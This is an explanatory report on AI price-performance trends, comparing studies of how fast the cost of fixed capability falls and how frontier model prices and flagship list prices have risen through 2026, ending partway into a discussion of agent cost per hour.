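# AI price-performance trends: how far they can be extrapolated and what could end them

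## What falls in price when AI gets cheaper

Price-performance is how much performance a dollar buys. For chips it means computing operations per dollar; for an AI model it means how well the model does a task at a given price. Since about 2021, the price of a given level of performance from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has fallen several-fold a year. Over the same period, the bill for using the best available model has tended to rise, and the rates that companies publish have followed a different trend from either. "AI is getting cheaper" can refer to any of these measures, and how long it will last depends on which one is meant.

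Such trends can help forecast when models will compete with human labour on cost and how widely people will have access to the best models, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. Investors also need such trends because their return depends on what computing will cost and what customers will pay for its output.

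### Tokens, training and inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens, often with one rate for input (what the user sends) and another for output. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which produces tokens the user never sees. OpenAI bills these tokens as output, so even a one-line answer can be expensive.

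A developer has to train a model before anyone can use it. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The first stage of training uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inference is the running of the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference consist of the same kind of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all users, whereas inference costs money at every request. This difference is important in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI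 trends.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token because it adds a backward pass, which uses about 4N to work out how to change each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

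Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rules above, training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and running the model takes 140 billion operations per token. The rules leave out the additional work that long inputs require. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

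### Three different prices

The price per token is the rate on the provider's price list. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can reach a given score or complete a given task on a given date. The frontier price is what it costs to run the best model available on that date.

The fixed-capability price and the frontier price can move in different directions at once. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article on an investment firm's website, Appenzeller (2024) looked for the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In November 2021 the only one was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached the same score for $0.06, so the fixed-capability price had fallen a thousandfold. Yet OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading model in late 2024, the same price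 as GPT-3 at launch. Because o1 is a reasoning model, it also uses many more tokens on a hard question, so the frontier price of an answer was higher than in 2021. The thousandfold figure may overstate the fall in price because, as Appenzeller concedes, developers can train models on the MMLU questions, which can raise a small model's score above its real ability.

A price list can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing an increase when the cost of doing the same work has fallen. Epoch AI compared two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell by only about 3x, which implies that the price per token was nearly three times as high for GPT-5.2.

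For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues price a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. In the same data, they find that the price of a fixed level of capability falls 5x to 10x a year, while the price of frontier performance rises 3x to 18x a year. They explain that if inference becomes 10x cheaper but the next small gain in the top score takes 100x as much inference, the new record costs 10x as much as the old one.

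### The price of a task as a product

Every price for AI work breaks down in the same way:

**price of a task = operations needed × cost of one operation × the seller's markup**

The number of operations depends on how many tokens the task takes and how large the model is. The cost of each operation covers chips, energy and buildings. It also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work. If a chip is idle half the time, each operation costs nearly twice as much. The markup is the ratio of the price to the running cost. It has to cover training, research and profit, and it falls below 1 when a company sells at a loss.

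By the 2N rule, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ operations, which would put the running cost at 0.14 cents. If the provider charges twice its running cost, the customer pays 0.28 cents, or $2.80 per million tokens. Real costs could well be higher, because the 10¹⁷ figure comes from a model of training budgets, and chips generally do less useful work per second when generating text than when training.

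The equation is true by definition, since the markup is whatever part of the price the other two terms don't account for. It is useful for sorting the causes of a price fall. Among those that Appenzeller lists, smaller models and better tuning after the main training run reduce the number of operations needed. Better chips make each operation cheaper. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce the markup by letting many providers sell the same product. Some causes involve more than one term. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, requires both chips that can work at that precision and a model that tolerates it. It also has an obvious end point, and Appenzeller doubts that it will keep producing savings at the same pace.

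Because the price is a product, yearly rates of change multiply. Each rate is given here as an annual factor, the number of times cheaper something becomes in a year, so 3x means the price falls to one third. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues estimate 5.3x a year for models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score. For open-weight models alone, they estimate 4.6x. The ratio of the two, 1.15, roughly indicates how much shrinking markups contributed. They then divide the 4.6 by 1.43 to account for cheaper chips, which leaves 3.2x for algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the computing needed for a fixed result.

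The rate of 5.3x a year would fall to 3.7x without further gains from chips, or to about 1.65x without algorithmic gains. The split between drivers is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval around the 5.3 runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and on AIME, a mathematics test, the ratio representing competition is 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues derive the 1.43x hardware factor from a chip trend that they describe as a 30% yearly fall in cost, but the title of the work they cite gives it as a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3 and a fall in cost of only 23%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses the estimate, pairs 1.3x for hardware with 3.22x for algorithms, and these multiply to 4.2x instead of 4.6x. With 1.3x for chips, the algorithmic factor would have to be about 3.5x to reach 4.6x. The difference is small compared with the confidence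 interval, but over ten years 1.43x compounds to 36x and 1.3x to 14x.

### From annual factors to halving times

Many sources give the time in which a price halves instead of an annual factor. The conversion is

**halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor)**

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual factor | Fall in price over a year | Halving time | A $100 task after three years |
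|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 90% | 3.6 months | $0.10 |
| 5x | 80% | 5.2 months | $0.80 |
| 3x | 67% | 7.6 months | $3.70 |
| 1.49x | 33% | 1.7 years | $30 |
| 1.3x | 23% | 2.6 years | $46 |

Halving times make fast trends look more alike than they are. In the third column, the halving times for 10x and 3x a year differ by four months, but after three years a price falling 3x a year is 37 times as high as one falling 10x a year from the same starting price. Epoch AI imagines an AI system that can carry out a complex piece of software work for $50,000. After two years, the price would be $500 at 10x a year and about $5,600 at 3x. For many jobs, that difference would decide whether a person or a machine does them.

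The conversion also makes mismatched claims easier to spot. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall 1.9x and 1.6x a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9x to 900x a year. Most of the gap exists because Du tracks token prices within a market tier, where the models on sale keep improving, while Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score.

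### Scaling laws and cost trends

A cost trend tracks what computing or performance costs from year to year. It leaves open how much better a model becomes when its developer spends more. Researchers estimate that with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the computing used. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential ones for language models in 2020, and found that error fell smoothly along power laws: doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut it by about 5%. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the form that most later work uses:

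**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average).
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The fitted value is 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
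- D is the number of training tokens. The term B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, with a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163. It gives 1.99 for Gopher, an older model that took a similar amount of computing to train but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla was the better model and needed a quarter of the operations per token.

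The exact constants are less reliable than the form of the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants fit it poorly. The practical rule from the original work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has held up better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with many customers also cares about the computing needed for inference. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that took some 20% more computing than training Chinchilla. The formula, extrapolated well beyond the data used to fit it, predicts losses within 0.02 of each other for the two models, and the Llama model needs about a ninth of the operations per token. On these numbers, the savings in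 inference would offset the extra training computation after roughly a trillion tokens of use.

The formula doesn't include time. N and D grow only if someone pays for them, and cost trends determine how much a budget will buy next year. Forecasts therefore usually extrapolate both the formula and the cost trends. For example, *Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, expresses loss as a function of training operations C, L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155, and assumes that chips improve by 1.4x a year and algorithms by 2.8x. A fixed budget of $1,000 buys 10²⁰ operations at the start and the equivalent of about 930 times as many after five years, which lowers the loss of the resulting model from 2.55 to 1.99. If only chips improved, the loss would fall to 2.35. If the curve bent at larger scales, the forecast would be wrong even if both cost trends continued.

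## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

Most estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls use the same method. The researcher picks a test score, finds the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. Published factors still range from under 2x to 900x a year. Studies differ in what they count as the price, which models they include and how many months of data they use, and each choice can change the result several-fold.

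### The cheapest token at a given score

Appenzeller averaged each model's input and output prices and considered only OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and Meta's Llama family. Besides the thousandfold fall at an MMLU score of 42, Appenzeller found that the price of a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, fell 62x in 20 months, or about 12x a year. The often-quoted rule that prices fall 10x a year is based on the agreement between these two series.

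The first series fell unevenly. For nearly the same MMLU score, Epoch AI recorded prices of $60 per million tokens in November 2021, $20 in September 2022 and $2 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the thousandfold fall happened in those first 16 months, all of it from one company's price changes.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covers six benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chat. Whenever a model set a record on a benchmark, the researchers used its score as a threshold. They then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any before it. They excluded thresholds with fewer than four such prices. The price of reaching a threshold fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond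 fell by a factor of 40 a year.

The fastest and slowest trends deserve less weight than the median. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. That trend is based on four prices over seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, and the last and largest drop is due to a single small model, Microsoft's Phi 4. Expressing this 62-fold fall as 900x a year assumes another five months at the same pace. The slowest trends are for performance at the level of GPT-3.5. The analysis uses only 36 distinct prices, many of which appear in several trends.

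### Counting wrong answers and extra tokens

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses and how often it is wrong. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that includes both:

**cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct**

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 8 cents on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. To keep the figures finite, Erol and colleagues included a human expert alongside the models and used the cheapest option for each problem. Across ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024. At those rates, the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 and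 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. On basic arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off.

These rates aren't quite comparable with the others. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that decays towards a floor, and the halving time applies only to the part of the cost above the floor. If that part is 80% of the initial cost, one halving time reduces the total by 40%. Including the cost of a human expert also changes what is measured. With GPT-4o as the only model available, an average AIME problem cost $14.01, nearly all of it for the expert's time. With o3-mini it cost $2.03. Much of that saving came from a model solving problems that earlier models could not solve at any price, so it reflects a gain in capability as well as a fall in price.

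Coding shows a similar trend. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it over several rounds. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Two years later, Llama 3.3 70B reached the same score for $0.0014 per task, a fall of about 21x a year. Fitting one line to all the score levels together gives a halving time of two months, or 64x a year, and other reasonable fits range from 33x to about 145x a year. The series applies 2025 prices to models released earlier, so it may date some price cuts by open-weight hosts too early.

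### Pricing a whole test run

Gundlach and colleagues assembled a larger dataset than any of these. Their counts of the tokens each model used on a test came from Epoch AI. Their prices, which cover April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models and their prices. They used each model's cheapest provider and counted every price change as a new observation. The dataset has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They dropped free offers, which if anything slows the measured decline. They also dropped price increases caused by cheap hosts no longer offering an old model, which speeds it up.

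They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

**log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time**

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. The equation allows better models to cost more, and β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a given score. A β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

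The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues argue this is the relevant group because a buyer who cares about cost would not choose the others. They also report results without this restriction. The figures below are the factors by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. A value below 1 would mean prices rose.

| Models included | GPQA-Diamond | AIME (mock exams) | SWE-bench Verified |
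|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all licences | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7x (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) | too few models |
| All models | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2x (0.6 to 2.4) | 2.7x (1.4 to 5.2) | too few models |

The fall in price is well established for science questions and mathematics, but not for software repair, where the estimate rests on 13 observations and the interval on the frontier includes no progress. This gap matters because software is among the most commercially important uses of these models.

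The equation also assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every score, but the data contradict this. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score and fitted each band separately, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. The 5.3x figure averages these very different rates. Epoch AI had found the same pattern. One plausible reason is that developers can charge a premium for a score few models reach, which shrinks as rivals catch up, while little premium remains at scores that many small models reach. If so, the price decline at any given score should slow as more models reach it. Epoch AI's data are mixed on this point, because after January 2024 prices fell faster even at levels that models had first reached earlier.

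### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues base their split of the GPQA-Diamond trend into competition (1.15x), hardware (1.43x) and algorithms (3.2x) on the assumption that open-weight models sell at close to their running cost. On AIME, the same steps give

**11.7 = 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)**

In logarithmic terms, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on GPQA-Diamond and just under half on AIME. With the hardware factor of 1.3x that the hardware source's title supports, the algorithmic factor on AIME would be 3.6x, and hardware's share on GPQA-Diamond would drop from 21% to 16%. The choice of hardware factor doesn't change the total, but it changes the estimated shares of chips and software, which matter to any forecast that assumes one of the two will stall.

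The competition factor is the weakest part of the split. The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both benchmarks, so the true factor could be 1. The method also counts any technical lead of closed models as competition. Open-weight prices fell at nearly the same rate on the two benchmarks, 4.6x and 4.7x, so almost all of the difference between GPQA-Diamond and AIME is assigned to competition. If the closed laboratories learned to train for mathematics sooner than others, the 2.5x competition factor includes a good deal of technical progress.

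An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, using prices from mid-2025, shows how much the estimate depends on the method, even with the same question and data source. When they grouped open-weight models by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tracked the cheapest in each group, prices fell about 12x a year. A regression on all the open-weight models gave a fall of 3x to 4x a year. Input tokens were also getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, which matters for reasoning models because most of their cost is output. In reply to a commenter, the team accepted that many hosts set prices for fast responses, so even the price of an open-weight model may be some way above the lowest possible running cost.

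### Measurements from late 2026

Two larger studies published in the autumn of 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. The study uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches each score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this decline is six times as fast as that of computing and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

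The best-known example from that study shows a faster price decline than the study's average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026, a decline of roughly 90x a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, also finds a recent rate well above 13x a year. Using Artificial Analysis's cost per task, it estimates that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year before, and that the decline is accelerating.

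*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Zhu then regressed price on capability and month to estimate how the price of a given capability changed across all models on sale. Statisticians have long used this method, called a hedonic index, to track computer prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, with a 95% interval of 1.1x to 2.4x. The OECD index that Zhu uses for comparison fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year.

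Zhu's monthly figures complicate extrapolation. Half of the total decline occurred in two months of 2025, February and September, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the interval for those months allows for a modest fall or a rise. The price per token of a given capability may therefore have stopped falling while CatalystNeuro saw the price per task falling faster than ever. Both can be true if new models need fewer tokens per task, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Zhu could not test this because the available token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the per-task data included only 14 of the 87 models that made up the cheapest routes in Roodman's study.

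### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest token at a fixed MMLU score | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | about 10x |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a former record score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
| Erol and colleagues | One correct answer in mathematics, from a model or a person | May 2024 to Feb 2025 | 3.2x and 24.5x |
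| Gundlach and colleagues | A full test run, frontier models | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 4.7x to 11.7x |
| Roodman | Cheapest route to a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13x |
| Zhu | List price per token, all models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.4x to 2.4x |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's: they price whole test runs instead of tokens, their analysis starts later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

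The token argument is partly right, but it can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use so many tokens. For the other models, it checked six of its trends against the cost of running the tests. The two measures fell at similar rates. The largest difference was a fall of 200x a year on one measure and 400x on the other.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Epoch AI's longer series includes an unusually rapid early phase. This is harder to accept, because Epoch AI found its fastest declines after January 2024, and its median decline rose from 50x to 200x when it excluded earlier data. If the period covered explains the difference, the slowdown must have come during 2025. In a mid-2025 analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues did report that the overall trend seemed to be slowing.

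The remaining differences, the number of models and the way each study draws its lines, probably matter most. Epoch AI starts each line when a model sets a record, when its price is likely to include a premium for being the best, and ends it a few months or years later at the cheapest model that matches that score. A line can rest on as few as four prices, so one unusually cheap release can determine its slope. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues uses dozens of models with many different scores, so each model has less influence on the result. When they include only the strongest models, their estimate of 31x falls within Epoch AI's range.

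Zhu's figure is much lower partly because it tracks the typical model rather than the cheapest one. But even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell just 1.6x a year among models above the January 2025 median of capability, and 2.3x among those above the top quartile. Both thresholds are modest by 2026 standards, and the slow rates agree with the 1.7x that Gundlach and colleagues found for weak models. The figure also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu's index fell 7x a year when every model counted equally and about 21x when heavily used models counted more. Customers moved towards models that offered more capability for the money, so the price they paid for a given level of capability may have fallen much faster than list prices suggest.

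Du reports that the median raw list price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, around 4x a year. Within market tiers, prices fell only 1.6x to 1.9x. The median fell faster at least partly because small, cheap models came to make up more of the market, so its fall is weak evidence of how much the price of a given level of performance fell.

### Contamination, distillation and the models left out

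All these rates depend on test scores, so training on the test questions could exaggerate any of them. Epoch AI notes that using knowledge of a benchmark to guide training seems to have become more common since 2024, which is also when it found the fastest price declines.

Zhu ran the most direct check for contamination. The capability scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early models to recent ones. On six of the nine Zhu could test, models from different years scored differently than their overall capability would predict. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other changes between model generations. Removing the six benchmarks hardly affected the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them. Under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the annual factor by which the price falls dropped, from 2.1x to 1.4x in one case and from 2.4x to 1.5x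 in the other, so the suspect benchmarks contributed more than half of the decline in logarithmic terms. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been chance.

Other evidence suggests that contamination can't account for most of the large declines. Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, because people type their own prompts and vote for the better of two replies. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's Arena rating fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of more than 500 in 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU or GPQA Diamond fell more slowly. Developers are also unlikely to train for WeirdML's tasks, yet the price of a given WeirdML score fell at least as fast as prices on most other benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect, since Arena voters may reward a fluent style that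 small models copy easily. Still, if contamination were the main cause, prices should have fallen noticeably more slowly on these two measures.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The distilled model saves money for buyers whose work resembles the test, but its price covers only the cost of running it, not the cost of the larger model that produced its training material. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason why prices fall fastest at high scores, and their algorithmic factor includes it. None of the six studies in the table separates distilled models from the rest, so they don't show how much of the trend depends on someone continuing to pay for larger models to copy.

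The last row of the Gundlach results is the strongest challenge to the trend. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, and the interval includes a rise. Adjusted for cheaper chips, the factor is 0.85, which would mean the typical open-weight model needed more computing than its predecessors for the same score. On AIME the price fell 2.7x a year, so the stagnation doesn't extend to every benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues think developers of non-frontier models had other goals, such as speed or abilities the test doesn't cover.

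Part of the difference may be statistical. The cheapest of 200 offers is likely to cost less than the cheapest of ten, even if sellers on the whole have not become more efficient. In Zhu's data, the number of models above the January 2025 median capability grew from 14 at the start of the period to 268 at the end. Buyers still benefit from the extra choice, but it will stop lowering the minimum price once the market stops growing so fast.

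The saving also goes only to buyers who switch models. Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price once it is on sale, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. In Zhu's data, the list price of a model that stayed on the market fell by about 7% a year.

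## The rising price of the most capable models

Matching last year's record score usually costs a fraction of what it did then. Buyers who always want the best model miss most of that saving, because they keep moving to newer models that are larger or reason for longer. The price of frontier performance rises whenever the amount of inference needed for a new record grows faster than the price of inference falls. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference use grows 100x while its unit price falls 10x, so the total cost rises 10x.

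### What a new record costs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3x to 18x yearly rise in the frontier price from the cost of running the top-scoring model at each date on GPQA-Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The price of reaching a fixed score, meanwhile, falls 5x to 10x a year. If reaching the record score costs $100, then at the slow end of both ranges the same score costs $20 a year later and the new record costs $300, which is 15 times as much. At the fast end, the two prices are $10 and $1,800, a ratio of 180. A buyer who can accept last year's best performance avoids most of the expense. The 3x to 18x range is based on only seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other two tests.

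Part of the progress in scores also reflects higher spending. Among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for the cost of running the test, the rate fell to 0.68, enough to reach only 66%. On this comparison, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The share is about a third if the 0.68 is compared instead with the rate for record-setting models, which improved by 1.00 a year. Among the seven record-setters alone, controlling for price made no difference to the trend, but seven models are too few to settle the matter. The regression also does not show that spending caused the gains, since laboratories may use their best training methods on their most expensive models.

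Results on the other two tests depend less on spending. The same comparison on frontier models gives a share of 15% for AIME and 19% for SWE-bench Verified, although the second figure is based on only 13 observations. Models that cost $0.10 to run on AIME took about three months to match the scores of models that cost $1.00. On GPQA-Diamond, the best score available below a fixed price had roughly stopped rising.

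OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified. If the trend continues, Gundlach and colleagues think access to the best models may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets. Development may also slow, because laboratories improve models partly by having them attempt many hard tasks, and those attempts become more expensive just as the tests do.

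### List prices of flagship models

The price of a test run can rise because the model uses more tokens or because each token costs more. Tokens from the leading models were mostly getting cheaper until 2025, but they have been getting more expensive since.

| Company and model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | $30 | $60 |
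| OpenAI GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional) | 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
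| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | by June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | June and Sept 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Nov 2025 | $2 | $12 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon (introductory) | Oct 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | from 1 Dec 2026 | $4 | $20 |

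The price tracker LMMarketCap lists GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens, and another tracker, UsagePricing, lists GPT-5 at $10. The price fell sixfold between the two models, though OpenAI charged $60 for o1 in late 2024. OpenAI's own price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6 Astra at $50, five times the price of GPT-5 a year earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $40. Input prices swung further, falling from $30 to $1.25 and then rising to $8. OpenAI's flagship is still cheaper per token than GPT-4 was, by a third for output and almost three quarters for input.

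Anthropic's prices followed a similar path. *AI API Pricing October 2026* (2026), an online price guide, lists output prices of $75 for Claude Opus 4 and $25 for the later Opus models. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Fable, a more capable and more expensive line. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the price at $50 for the September update, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company cut it to $40 for the next version.

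Google priced Gemini 3 Pro at $12, up from $10 for its predecessor. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an output price for Gemini 4 Argon of $10 until 30 November 2026 and $20 afterwards. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that the increase took effect on schedule. Google also plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, in January 2027. A trend line through launch prices would miss both doublings.

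Whether the price rose or fell also depends on which product counts as the flagship. OpenAI has long sold "Pro" versions at much higher rates, and LMMarketCap lists GPT-5 Pro at $120 for output and GPT-5.5 Pro at $180. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra under the name GPT-6 Pro. Astra was a 3.6x price cut from GPT-5.5 Pro but a 1.7x increase from the ordinary GPT-5.5. Faster service costs extra. Anthropic doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for answers up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027.

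For long tasks, the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, matters more than the ordinary rates. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, reuses the same growing history at each step. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its ordinary rates by 20% and its rate for reading cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40.

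A higher token price doesn't necessarily make the work more expensive. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a test of coding agents by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher, with both at their highest reasoning setting. Astra's list price was 2.5 times Sol's promotional rate, so it probably used far fewer tokens. That fits OpenAI's claim that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

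### What an agent costs per hour of human work

Price comparisons on fixed tests don't capture agents' growing ability to complete longer tasks, which is a large part of recent progress. METR, a research organisation, measures this ability with the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and many forecasts of automation extend that trend. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, asks whether the cost of running agents on these tasks has grown faster than the time horizon. If both triple every year, an agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the trend will increasingly include tasks that agents can complete but only at a price no one could afford.

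Ord's measure is

**hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / time horizon**

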